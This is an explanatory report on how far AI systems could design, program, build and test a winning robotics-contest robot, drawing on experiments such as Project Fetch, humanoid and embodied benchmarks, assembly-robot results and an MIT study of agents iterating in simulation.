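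For the 2017–18 season, Tabor and colleagues calculated that their robot could be off by at most 3 inches (7.6 cm) and still pick up a cone. A 5% error reaches that limit after 1.5 m, less than halfway across the 3.7 m field.

Closed-loop control measures the error and keeps correcting it. The most common formula is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control:

u = P·e + I·∫e dt + D·de/dt

Here u is the command to the motor, and e is the error, the target minus the measured value. P, I and D are constants that an engineer tunes for each machine. The proportional term drives the motor harder when the robot is further from its target. The integral term adds up past errors, so it keeps growing if friction holds the robot just short of its target. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and reduces overshoot.

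In the two-metre example, the proportional term is enough. Suppose the program measures the remaining distance in metres and sets the speed in metres per second to twice that number, up to a maximum of 0.5. The robot with the weak battery cruises at 0.475 m/s until 25 cm remain and then slows down. Instead of stopping 10 cm short, it gets within 1 cm of the target after about 5.4 seconds, 0.3 seconds later than a robot with a healthy battery.

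This only works if the measurement is right. If the wheels slip, a robot that counts wheel turns will stop in the wrong place. The robot also has to control its direction, because setting off 3° off course puts it about 10 cm to one side after 2 m, even if it drives the right distance.

### Why driverless matches are harder

VEX AI is difficult partly because cameras have to replace a driver's eyes. As aadishv points out, drivers can see the whole field and judge distances well, while a robot sees only what its cameras face. The robot also has to carry a computer that can process the images quickly. Robots stay on their own side for the first 30 seconds of a match but can go almost anywhere for the remaining 90, so a game piece may have moved by the time a robot reaches it. The programs can also be very large. A member of the UT Austin team estimated that its VEX U code once exceeded 100,000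 lines, including some outside software.

Simple software is sometimes enough to win. According to aadishv, some teams extend a reliable fixed routine to fill the first 30 seconds, do little or nothing afterwards, and still often win. An AI might therefore win matches at a weak event with a well-tested routine and very little sensing, but it would probably need more to beat a team like UT Austin's 2025 champions.

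In the 2026 WPI project *Robotic Design for Strategic Adversarial Games*, Herbstzuber, Kajaia and colleagues set out to build a fully autonomous robot that could compete with the human-driven robots of high school teams. The table compares this robot's software with that of the 2016 robot.

| Layer | 2016 robot | 2026 robot |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Dead reckoning | Monte Carlo localisation with lidar |
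| Game pieces | Clusters of lidar points | Neural network using four cameras |
| Path | Hard-coded detours | Controller that looks ahead and compares possible movements |
| Next action | Nearest piece | Neural network trained by self-play |

The students trained the vision network on 200,000 computer-generated scenes. For pieces between 0.8 and 1.6 m away, 92% of its detections were correct, and it found 82% of the pieces. Beyond 3.2 m, these figures fell to 79% and 61%, so the robot often has to choose its next action without knowing about every piece on the field. Herbstzuber and colleagues do not state whether the test images were real or computer-generated.

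The network that chooses actions was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that lead to success. It played about 26 million simulated games against earlier versions of itself in 150 hours. At two minutes a game, that would take almost 100 years on a real field. Its input is a list of the positions of the robots, balls and goals. On a real field, it depends on the other layers to get these positions right.

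The students tested the main functions in simulation and then moved them to a real robot. They report that the software could play the full game in simulation but give no results from real matches, so it is unclear how well the robot would do against a human driver.

Much of the 2026 robot's software consists of public packages for navigation and control, which a coding agent can also install. The agent would still have to adapt them to its robot and get all the layers to work together, which can be a large job. Tabor and colleagues developed four of the layers as separate prototypes and left full integration as future work.

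### Project Fetch

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much an AI system helps people program an unfamiliar robot. In August 2025 the company randomly split eight employees, none experienced in robotics, into two teams of four. Each team had a day to get a commercial robot dog to fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude, and the other had only the internet and its own knowledge.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. The other team was misled by wrong information online and had still not connected by lunch, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. However, the other team was faster at writing a program to drive the robot. Its operator had to steer from occasional still pictures,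 while the Claude team's program provided live video.

With only two teams, chance or who was on each team could explain much of the difference. As Anthropic acknowledges, the staff were also used to working with Claude every day, which probably slowed the team without it.

In June 2026 Anthropic published a sequel, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone in three trials. A researcher still plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt, and approved Claude's commands and its moves to the next task.

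| | People without Claude | People with Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the four tasks that both human teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Robot fetched the ball by itself | No | No | No |

This is a huge speedup, but on a fairly narrow set of tasks. The dog came with working legs and sensors, and Claude did not have to write the low-level code that makes it walk. The human times come from beginners, so they don't show how long a good student team would take.

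The failure to fetch the ball is more relevant to a contest, where robots constantly have to collect and move loose objects. Opus 4.7 got the dog behind the ball, in position to knock it back, but couldn't control it well enough to return the ball. People controlling the dog manually could do this after some practice, because they saw when the ball went off course and adjusted their next push. A researcher with more robotics experience also programmed the dog to fetch the ball by itself. Ilie and colleagues think Claude could very likely do the same with more time and better supporting software. Opus 4.7 is now well behind the best models, so a newer one might already succeed.

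### Programs that people have partly written already

AI-written robot programs often call ready-made functions for finding an object, planning a movement or gripping something. *SimEX* (2026) notes that when a model writes a program in one go, without trying it on the robot, its success often depends on how well people designed these functions. The CaP-X project compared twelve leading models with human-written robot programs, and none was as reliable in a single attempt, according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*. Without the ready-made functions, even the best models failed, although extra computation and repeated attempts narrowed the gap.

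The manufacturer of a robot dog supplies the code for many of these functions. An AI that designs a new robot would have to write and test that code itself, starting with the motor control, before the robot could raise its arm or reverse its intake.

Coding agents improve greatly when they can see what went wrong. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews a system called ASPIRE, which records camera images before and after each of the program's actions and reruns the repaired code. This process and a library of saved fixes raised average success on a set of simulated tasks from 14% to 62%.

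An agent working on a real robot also has to determine whether its last attempt succeeded. In another test that Li and colleagues describe, the best of thirteen AI systems judged the outcome of a robot's action with a balanced accuracy of only 77%, where guessing would score 50%. This should matter less in the people-as-hands version of the milestone, because people can report that the robot dropped the ball.

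### Controlling the robot live

In Project Fetch, Claude wrote programs to control the robot. A language model can also control a robot live by reading the sensors, choosing a movement, waiting for the result and choosing again. This lets it respond to events nobody planned for, but the robot has to wait for each decision.

In *Claude plays robotics* (2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second. Without extended reasoning, the models they tested could give only 0.2 to 0.4 a second, which is 200 to 400 times too slow, so the researchers paused the simulator while the model chose. Even so, no model completed more than 5.5% of a set of kitchen tasks by directly moving a robot arm. The same models did much better when they could write a program or give instructions to a controller trained in advance. But on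 a real robot dog with such a controller, none of them could complete one loop of an office corridor, because they missed turnings or lost track of where they were.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is much better at moving a robot directly. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports an Nvidia test on simulated handling tasks, in which Astra succeeded 66.3% of the time when it controlled the robot directly and 74.8% when it worked in a continuing coding session. Two specialised robot models that Nvidia ran for comparison succeeded 36.8% and 28.0% of the time.

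Speed is still the problem. In the direct test, Astra took an average of 18.6 seconds per decision, while the specialised models took milliseconds. At that rate, a robot would get only six decisions in a two-minute match. Moving at 0.5 m/s, it would travel more than 9 m between decisions, compared with 6 mm if it received 83 commands a second. It would therefore have to keep stopping, and an opponent could take the game piece while it waited.

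Some of this delay comes from the internet connection. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* points out that Astra is far too large to run on board a robot. A robot that depended on it during a match would need a reliable connection in the competition hall and rules that allowed one.

Better control software can remove some of the waiting. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a Robocurve experiment in which Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in five of ten attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. New tools let Astra adjust the speed and send several commands without waiting for another AI response between them. It then succeeded in all ten attempts and typically took four minutes, which is still longer than a match in any of the four contests.

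### The humanoid test

In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested nine language models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. The models wrote and ran code to control the robot during each task, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself. The scored runs used rooms with a different layout and lighting.

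OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes across ten household and industrial tasks. It scored 71.0 out of 100, including credit for partly finished tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 57.5, and Gemini 4 Neon scored 46.2.

The results varied greatly by task. According to Laurente-Ticong, all nine models got full marks for walking around packages in a warehouse, and Astra also got full marks on tasks with a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor. If Astra passed all ten episodes of each, these four tasks accounted for 40 of its 61 successes. None of the models got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they put only five dishes in the rack. Gripping was a persistent problem. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed it between its palms without closing its fingers.

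A humanoid hand is difficult to control, and a contest robot rarely needs one. A team can instead fit rollers that pull in a ball even when the robot arrives slightly off centre. The right mechanism makes the robot easier to program, which could help an AI that both designs and programs it. The humanoid test could not measure this because the models had to use the body they were given.

### Writing the program before the match

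The delay matters less if the AI writes a program before the match and the robot's own computer runs it. *Embodied First Exam*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), tested AIs on simulated tasks selected to be hard, both with the simulation paused while the AI thought and without pauses. GPT-6 Astra solved 23 of 54 tasks with the pauses and 17 without them. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 10 to 4, and Gemini 4 Argon from 15 to 5.

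The agents relied more on programs when time was short. They controlled the robot one step at a time in 61% of the sampled attempts with pauses, but used a program in 97% of those without. In a simulated badminton match, for example, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that located the shuttlecock with two cameras, predicted its flight and swung the racket. Astra read the program's records and revised the code during breaks in play, and won 11–4.

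A contest team could use an agent in the same way between matches if the rules allow it, as Robocon's do. The badminton result is encouraging because it involved a fast-moving object and an opponent, but it was a single match in simulation, with a robot someone else had designed.

Seeing accurately remains difficult. On a broader set of 391 tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 28% from sensor readings alone and 45% when it could also ask for the exact position and state of every object. A contest robot doesn't get that help unless its designer adds better sensors.

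Some tasks also need more than a hand-written program. In simulated two-a-side soccer, the agents had to control every joint of two humanoids. When Wang and colleagues provided a graphics processor, training software and practice copies of the match, the agents won four of 20 matches, all with controllers they had trained by reinforcement learning. Without these resources, they wrote the walking code by hand and won none of 20 matches. The researchers can't tell which resources made the difference. Most contest robots have wheels and don't need to learn to walk, but an agent might still use training to choose tactics, as the WPI students did.

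### Designing the body, sensors and program together

The robots in the MIT experiment had no sensors to guide them. Nehme and colleagues had the agents write open-loop programs and tested them in simulation against only small disturbances, such as a start 1 mm off centre. A collision in a contest could easily push a robot several centimetres off course.

Adding sensors would change the design as well as the program. A camera needs a clear view, so the designer has to keep the arm out of the way. A lidar unit takes up space and adds weight. The motors must also respond quickly enough to make the corrections the program calls for. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot opening a drawer. If the robot measures the resistance but can't reduce its force promptly, the cause may be the controller, the transmission or the stiffness of the mechanism.

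An agent would have to work out whether to move a sensor, change a gear or rewrite the code, and none of these experiments tested that. Nehme and colleagues let the agents change the robot's body but gave them no sensors. Project Fetch, the humanoid test and *Embodied First Exam* had sensors but fixed bodies. *Embodied First Exam* comes closest, with a group of tasks where agents tune a controller in one simulator, then try it in another that behaves differently and can revise it after each trial.

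How much this gap matters depends on the contest. An AI might win 2.007 with a driver or a simple routine, so its robot might not need most of the sensing. Robocon's Robot 2 has to tell real blocks from fake ones without a driver while the opposing team's robots are in play, so the AI would need to design a body, sensors and a program that work together.

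## Building, repairing and driving the robot

After an AI system has designed and programmed the robot, the robot still has to be built and kept running. In the people-as-hands version of the milestone, people do this work, and the difficulty is keeping their judgement out of the design. The fully automated version requires machines to do it, and as of December 2026, no robot appears to have built a working contest robot from a new design.

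### From file to working machine

Before a printer can make a part, someone has to choose which way up to print it, how solid to make the inside and where to add temporary supports. These choices affect strength, because printed plastic tends to split between layers. Nehme and colleagues fixed the plastic, the density and a minimum wall thickness of 1.2 mm for all their agents. They estimate 106 hours of printing for the 19 robots that had printed parts, or between five and six hours per robot, so redoing a bad print can take an afternoon.

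If a hole is slightly too tight, builders usually sand it until the axle fits. That corrects a mistake in the AI's drawing, and unless they tell the AI, it will probably repeat the mistake in the next part. Machinists also correct drawings. A milling cutter is round, so it can't cut a perfectly sharp inside corner, and a machinist who receives a drawing with one will usually round it off. In a strict people-as-hands entry, the drawing would have to go back to the AI.

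Wiring leaves even more to the builder. The MIT kit had ready-made plugs, and software checked that every lead could reach its socket. A robot with custom electronics also needs soldered joints, and its cables need enough slack for an arm to move but must stay clear of the gears. Experienced builders tie down a loose cable out of habit, but if the instructions did not say where the cable should run, the builder has designed that part of the robot.

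After assembly, the moving parts usually need adjusting. Gears that press together too hard waste power, and gears too far apart slip. In one of the early MIT builds, the motor whined but the wheels didn't turn because the gears did not mesh firmly. Nehme and colleagues also list drivetrains built too tight, lopsided assembly and parts working loose among the causes of failed runs. A person finds such faults by spinning a wheel or wiggling a joint, but the AI only learns of them if the person reports them.

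A builder can report honestly and still help the AI diagnose a fault, for example by saying "the left rear axle feels stiff" instead of "the robot stopped halfway up." One remedy is for the AI to write a checklist before each inspection, so that the builder tests every wheel and joint and reports every result. The MIT agent did something similar when it asked for bench tests in which people hung bricks of known weight from a joint until the joint gave way.

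The MIT researchers' rule was to repair whatever broke in an earlier try, but only back to the design as specified. That would be harder to follow at a tournament. If a bracket snaps ten minutes before a match and there is no spare, someone will want to improvise. A good AI designer would plan for this by ordering spare brackets or making the whole arm removable with a few screws.

Each of these contributions is small, but together they could rescue a design that would otherwise have failed. A sponsor could test for this by having two groups build the robot separately from the same instructions. If both copies work equally well, the robot's performance probably did not depend on the builders' own judgement. Nehme and colleagues built each design only once, so they could not separate assembly errors from faults in the design.

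### Building time and design for assembly

The 135 robots in the MIT experiment contained about 13,000 pieces and took an estimated 240 hours to build, repair and test. The total is rough because the researchers extrapolated from the time it took to build one 125-piece robot. They allowed 43 seconds per piece, plus 30 minutes for each pairing of robot and course to cover repairs, resetting the course and filming. By this estimate, assembly took about 154 hours and the other work about 86.

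The median passing design has 114 pieces, so it takes about 82 minutes to assemble. Testing can take longer than building. The four robots designed to cross all ten obstacles had only 231 standard pieces in total, plus their printed structures, but took 23 hours of work because each had to run on ten courses.

Most of the robots were more complicated than they needed to be. The median design had 2.6 times as many pieces as the passing design with the fewest pieces for the same task, and a quarter of all pieces were pins, bushes and connectors that only joined other parts. The analysis also found that, in the median design, parts placed earlier would block 20 insertions. For example, a pin may have to enter a hole that is already behind a beam. The builder must then assemble the parts in a different order or take something apart.

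Engineers try to avoid such problems through design for assembly, which means designing a product so that it is easy to put together. They combine parts where possible, leave room for hands and tools, and let most parts go in from the same direction. Nehme and colleagues adapted a standard measure of how well a design does this:

E = 3 s × N / T

N is the smallest number of parts the machine could have, counting its motors, wheels, axles, one frame and anything else that must be separate. T is the estimated assembly time. It includes penalties for awkward steps, for example 3 seconds for a blocked part, 6 for a cable and 10 for a chain. An efficiency of 100% would mean the robot had only essential parts and each took 3 seconds to fit.

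The median efficiency was 16%, and 22% of the parts were essential. A 114-piece robot would therefore have about 25 essential parts, which gives an ideal building time of 75 seconds. The formula then estimates an actual time of about eight minutes, but the measured building rate gives 82 minutes. Nehme and colleagues acknowledge that the formula underestimates real building times, so it is useful only for comparing designs.

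The agents had no reason to make their robots easy to build. The researchers asked them to pass, and later to make the robot lighter or faster, and told them to "use more pieces if needed". A simulated robot with 300 pieces took the agent no longer to assemble than one with 30. When asked for lighter robots, the agents removed a lot of unnecessary structure, so they would probably simplify assembly too if asked.

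Simpler robots may also be more reliable. Comparing a design that crossed its real obstacle with one that failed, the successful design had fewer pieces about two-thirds of the time. This is probably partly because hard obstacles require more complicated robots. The efficiency score predicted success about as well, but it added little after accounting for the number of pieces.

### What robots could assemble in 2026

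*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, reviews what robots could do without human control as of February 2026. Warehouse robots could pick up a wide variety of items with over 99% reliability, but assembly was far behind. No robot had tried to connect all the cables inside a PC case. In the closest attempt at assembling flat-pack furniture, a robot at Berkeley positioned the planks while a person did all the screwing. The last plank had special handles, probably because the robot could not grip it otherwise.

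Google DeepMind has since released two better robot models. The first, released in July, let a humanoid tie knots and seal ziplock bags, though Google DeepMind (2026) was still working towards human precision and speed. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports success rates of only 40% for the ziplock bag and 36% for screwing in a light bulb.

In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the second model, which powered humanoids on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The humanoids took loose metal brackets from bins and put them in trays in the order each vehicle needed, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). They succeeded 96% of the time.

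The robots only sorted the parts, although UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* describes this as assembly. Human technicians still did the more complex assembly, as Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) shows.

The table compares these and other results with the jobs involved in building a contest robot.

| Robot task | Result | Similar job on a contest robot |
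|---|---|---|
| Sorting brackets into trays | 96% success | Fetching the right parts |
| Plugging in rigid connectors | 100% success, 27 seconds each | Connecting a circuit board |
| Plugging flexible cables into battery packs | 99% success at human speed, on a factory line | Wiring |
| Threading shoelaces | 83% success, five times slower than a person | Routing a cable |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% success (July model) | Fitting a screw |
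| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% success (July model) | Removing a broken part |

The November model succeeded 30% to 100% more often than its predecessor, depending on the task. Even if its success rate with the light bulb doubled, it would still fail more than a quarter of the time.

Robots do best at tasks they repeat many times in a setting arranged to suit them. The Mercedes-Benz robots had a few weeks of extra training before they went to work. Building a contest robot involves little of this repetition, since a team may build each version only once and then change the parts. Rivière and Denain say the main bottleneck in robotics is the ability to cope with new objects, settings and tasks.

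Assembly also requires many steps in a row to succeed. If a robot fitted each of 114 pieces correctly 96% of the time and could not fix its mistakes, it would finish only 0.96^114 ≈ 1% of its builds without an error. At 99% per piece it would finish 32%, and at 99.9%, 89%. These figures are pessimistic because real robots can notice some errors and try again. But DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects even the last 4% on repetitive work to be difficult, according to UA.News. A robot that builds other robots also needs both accuracy on particular tasks and a broad range of tasks, but Parada says developers have to choose between them.

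The AI designer could make the robot easier to build by reducing it to its 25 essential parts, replacing screws with snap joints, and choosing plugs large enough for a gripper to handle. With 25 parts, a builder that installs each one correctly 99% of the time would finish 78% of its builds without an error.

Researchers have already combined AI design with robot assembly for simpler objects. Nehme and colleagues list several such projects, including Blox-Net (2025), in which AI designs block structures for a robot to build, and Prompt-to-Product, which uses two robot arms. IDfRA (2026) adds a step in which the system checks and revises its own designs. But Blox-Net and IDfRA did not have to produce objects that perform a task, and block structures have no motors or wiring.

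A language model might also supervise the robot arm during assembly. Anthropic found that even the best supervising models still make a trained arm controller perform slightly worse than it does on its own. But the strongest models already help with tasks the controller cannot do alone, and assembling an unfamiliar machine would often be such a task.

Repair would probably be the last job to automate, because nobody knows in advance what will break. Robots also typically work three to ten times more slowly than people, according to Rivière and Denain, so an 82-minute build would take them between four and 14 hours. That might be acceptable overnight in a workshop, but not between matches. Replacing a whole wheel unit or arm would be more realistic than mending one.

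### Does a robot need a sense of touch?

Roboticists disagree about whether more training of the current kind will be enough. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, argued in 2025 that it will not. Developers train robots largely on videos and recordings of people operating robots remotely, which capture little of what a hand feels. People use touch to sense that an object is slipping or a screw is jamming, and he argues that robots cannot learn this from data that leaves it out. He also points out that engineers spent decades working out how to record and process speech and images before AI learned to handle them, and that there is no comparable tradition of recording and processing touch.

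The best reply is that robots have learned delicate tasks without touch sensors. The roboticist Benjie Holson, who devised a set of household challenges for humanoids, expected that putting a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter would require force sensing. In the Scientific American interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson says the company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone. People performed a task hundreds of times by operating the robot remotely, and a model learned from the recordings. A camera on the wrist can show how far the rubber fingertips bend, which indicates how hard the robot is pressing.

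Cameras also let a robot correct its movements as it makes them, which is called closed-loop control. Deepak Pathak, chief executive of the robotics company Skild AI, told a conference that people use their eyes this way when they pick up a bottle (Gordon, 2025, *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard*). But Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which delays its corrections.

These successes show that some fine tasks do not require touch sensors, but not that cameras are enough for reliable work on unfamiliar objects. Physical Intelligence's robot took about five times as long as a person to use the key and did not demonstrate the skill on other locks. It averaged a success rate of about 52% across Holson's challenges. Holson says that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make it fail, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times more data.

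Cameras are least useful where the contact is out of sight, such as when a screw enters its hole at a slight angle or a plug has not quite clicked into place. Building a contest robot involves many such contacts. Holson says touch sensors are still far worse, more expensive and more delicate than cameras, but developers are starting to use touch data. Infobae reports that the training for Gemini Robotics 2.5 used 5,000 hours of manipulation data to give different robots a shared sense of touch. A better test of Brooks's argument would be to train the same model with and without touch data and compare the two versions on assemblies that were not in the training data.

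### The driver's contribution

Driving is a separate skill, and a good driver can make up for a mediocre robot. Lopsided assembly and poor timing stopped some of the MIT robots because nobody was steering them. A driver would have compensated by holding the joystick slightly to one side. Such corrections make a contest with drivers easier for an AI to win, but they can also hide faults that the AI needs to know about.

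Driving practice could matter a great deal. If a new driver takes 15 seconds to collect and score a game piece and a practised one takes ten, the new driver would score eight pieces in a two-minute match and the practised driver would score 12 with the same robot. These numbers are illustrative, and neither the MIT experiment nor Project Fetch measured the effect of driving practice. But the University of Hong Kong's Robocon winners thought practice important enough to train their operators extensively.

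Drivers also need a finished robot to practise on. An AI that keeps improving the design until the last week may produce a better machine but leave its driver unprepared. It could reduce this problem by keeping the controls the same across versions, or by programming a button that lines up the arm automatically. It could also watch videos of practice matches and tell the driver what to work on.

The driver makes some tactical decisions during a match, so the AI doesn't determine all of the strategy. The opposing teams also have human drivers, so this matters less if the drivers are equally good. If a sponsor recruits a former champion to drive against beginners, a win is much weaker evidence that the AI's design is good.

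One way to measure the driver's contribution is to have the drivers swap robots after the tournament, once each has practised with the other robot. Suppose the average scores were as follows.

| | AI team's driver | Student team's driver |
|---|---|---|
| AI-designed robot | 60 | 50 |
| Student-designed robot | 55 | 45 |

The AI's team would win the official match 60 to 45. Ten points of that 15-point margin would come from the driver and only five from the robot. The AI would still deserve credit for the better robot, which would win by five points if the same person drove both.

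A simpler precaution is to choose the driver from the same group of students as the opposing drivers, limit practice to the hours other teams typically get, and publish the driver's name and experience before the event.

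## Why the number of attempts matters

Robots rarely work the first time, so a team's chances depend on how often it can build, test and correct its machine. Coding agents became good at programming through the same kind of repetition, which was practical because software tests take seconds and give exact results. An agent can revise and test its code perhaps hundreds of times a day.

A physical test takes hours, and its result can be misleading. A low battery or a loose pin may make a sound design fail, and a poor design may succeed by luck. In the MIT experiment, the robot crossed the obstacle in 127 of 188 filmed tries at the two easier levels. Eighteen designs never crossed, but each had at most three tries, so together they account for at most 54 of the 61 failures. The remaining failures, at least seven, came from robots that crossed on another try with the same program.

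Testing in a simulator avoids much of the delay. The MIT agents needed a few minutes for each simulated iteration, including their thinking time, while building and testing a typical robot took about two hours. Nehme and colleagues recorded 16,427 simulations and built 135 robots. The drawback is that some designs pass in simulation but fail when built. The sim-to-real gap is the share of passing designs that fail this way. If seven out of ten passing designs work on the real course, the gap is 30%.

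More planning would not remove the need to iterate. *Design delusions and prototyping*, a paper on engineering design, lists three reasons from earlier research: designers can't make every decision at once, they can't calculate a design directly from its requirements, and uncertainty forces them to change their plans. It also warns that extra rounds cost money and don't guarantee a proportional improvement.

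### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt has a probability p of producing a robot good enough to win, and the attempts are independent. The probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 20%, the chance of at least one success is 67% in five attempts and 99.9% in 30. By this formula, even a poor designer will almost certainly succeed given enough attempts.

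Real attempts are not independent, because the same designer usually makes them all from the same assumptions. If a team has misread a rule or measured the scoring rack wrongly, every version of its robot may fail for that reason. Let w be the probability of a shared flaw that defeats every attempt. The chance of success is then

(1 − w)(1 − (1 − p)^n),

which can never exceed 1 − w, however many robots the team builds.

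| Attempts | p = 5%, w = 0 | p = 20%, w = 0 | p = 5%, w = 30% | p = 20%, w = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 4% | 14% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% | 16% | 47% |
| 30 | 79% | 99.9% | 55% | 70% |
| 50 | 92% | over 99.9% | 65% | 70% |

Repeated failure is also evidence of a shared flaw. After n failures, the probability that there is one rises from w to

w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − p)^n).

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the team is relying on a wrong assumption that makes every attempt fail, and that otherwise each attempt independently has a 20% chance of winning. The probability that the assumption is wrong rises to 57% after five failures and 80% after ten. By then the team would do better to check its assumptions than to build another robot.

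Both formulas treat p and w as fixed, so they give a baseline for a designer who keeps trying without learning. A team that learns from its failures raises p, and one that finds the shared flaw can remove it.

### How many attempts fit into a season

The number of attempts is roughly the length of the season divided by the cycle time, which is how long it takes to design, make, assemble and test one version.

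| Season | Length | One-day cycle | One-week cycle | Four-week cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school FIRST season | 6 weeks | 42 | 6 | 1 |
| University semester | 15 weeks | 105 | 15 | 3 |
| Robocon, from rules to final | about 48 weeks | 336 | 48 | 12 |

An AI that designs quickly does not shorten the cycle by much if most of the time goes to getting parts, building and testing. Suppose a student team spends two days of each week on design and five on ordering, making, assembling and testing. If an AI did the design work instantly, the cycle would fall from seven days to five, and a semester would allow 21 attempts instead of 15. With p at 5% and no shared flaw, the chance of success would rise from 54% to 66%. An AI that took as long as the students but doubled p to 10% would raise the chance further, to 79%, with the original 15 attempts.

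Some students work much faster than this. In Robot in 3 Days, college students build a robot for the new FIRST Robotics Competition game as soon as the rules come out. The high school teams that compete get six weeks. Michigan Tech's *Ready, Set, Robot* (2025) describes how a club of more than 20 students built its robot in under 72 hours. They had ordered parts and had some of a drivetrain ready, but made all their decisions after they saw the game. They still had time for at least one substantial correction. On the second-to-last day, the robot's arm could not knock balls off a structure on the field, so they added a second arm.

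Most of them had taken part in FIRST, so they had plenty of experience, and there were many of them. North Dakota State University's team had eighteen people (Lidberg, 2026, *Building "Chad"*). If each of them worked 30 hours, their one robot took 540 hours of work, more than twice as long as the MIT researchers needed to build and test all 135 of theirs. The MIT figure leaves out design, but most of the difference is probably due to size and complexity. A physical iteration on a contest robot takes much more work than one on a machine made of 114 small pieces.

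Working this fast can leave a robot unfinished. *Challenge complete* (Jaehnig, 2026) reports that when Michigan Tech's club repeated the challenge in January 2026, it lacked the hardware to make the bumpers and ran out of time to fix a problem with the lights. Programming usually comes last in such projects, so delays affect it first. An AI could reduce this problem by writing and simulating the program while people are still building the robot.

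A test on an empty field can also mislead, because it leaves out the opponents. Kettering University (2026) held a practice contest four weeks into that year's FIRST season. Mechanisms that had worked well alone stalled among other robots, and many teams had changed parts of their designs by the end of the day. An AI entrant would need practice matches as well as solo tests, and each match takes people, a field and at least one other working robot. A student team at the high school TJHSST says it can never fully finish testing and hopes for a robot that works most of the time.

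### How the MIT agents used their simulations

With a single call and no simulator, the best language model passed only two of the 30 MIT tasks. The table shows how the four agents did when they could iterate in a simulator. The median number of simulations covers only the tasks they passed without a printed part.

| Agent | Median simulations to pass | Average ideas tried before passing | New ideas that beat the best design so far | Tasks passed |
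|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 43% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12 | 2.2 | 15% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.5 | 1.9 | 13% | 77% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 1.5 | 15% | 77% |

Two thirds of the steps between consecutive simulations adjusted the same machine, and most of the others changed only its program. In successful runs, the first design typically contained at least half the parts of the final one.

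Nehme and colleagues measured exploration by using software to group designs with similar shapes and parts, counting each group as one idea. On average, switching to a new idea improved an agent's best result three to four times as much as refining an old one. Yet runs that tried more ideas were no more likely to pass. This does not show that exploration is harmful, because an agent that passes early has no reason to explore further, but the number of ideas in the first ten simulations did not predict success either.

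The failed runs had plenty of simulations left to try something else. They went a median of 33 simulations without improvement. Agents tended to change machines when the rules allowed a printed part, not when they were stuck. In the second formula, a bad concept is a shared flaw that adjusting the details does not remove.

To make agents explore, the researchers required each one to name at least three concepts, simulate each concept once before repeating any, and switch to an untried mechanism when progress stopped. The agents then passed 23 of the 40 hardest tasks, compared with 19 before. With only one run per task, that difference could easily be due to chance. In the formula, Opus 5.5's better first concepts correspond to a higher p.

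### Correcting the simulator

Before the simulator used for these tasks, the researchers built one from published data about the parts and estimates of friction, joint strength and motor power. Fifteen robots designed by agents passed in that earlier simulator. The researchers built all 15 and ran them 44 times on the real courses, and none crossed. If each design had even an independent 20% chance of working, all 15 would fail only 3.5% of the time. The designs almost certainly shared a flaw, and the videos suggested that the simulator was the cause. Real tyres slipped more than simulated ones, gears lifted apart and loads shifted on slopes.

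An agent running on Opus 5.5 then began correcting the simulator. It first asked for bench tests of grip, joint strength and the lowest motor setting that would start a car, and replaced its estimates with the results.

Next, the agent compared videos of real runs with simulations of the same runs at matching moments, looking for physical effects that the simulator left out. For example, the battery box had come off a real robot on a steep ramp, but joints in the simulator never broke, so the agent made them release under too much force. It also added chains that skip under heavy load and a battery whose voltage sags. It made one change at a time and kept each one only if the simulator then reproduced the videos used for fitting and still did well on a separate validation set.

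The corrected simulator correctly predicted 35 of 38 real outcomes, including nine of the ten in the validation set. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, since the agent had fitted the simulator to most of the runs and had used the validation runs to decide which changes to keep. The designs from the main experiment are a stricter test because none of them existed when the agent made its corrections. Of the 86 designs that passed in simulation, 57 (66%) crossed the real course.

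| Level | Tasks | Passed in simulation | Crossed when built | Simulated passes that held | Tasks that ended in a working robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 39 | 30 | 77% | 75% |
| 2 | 40 | 28 | 19 | 68% | 48% |
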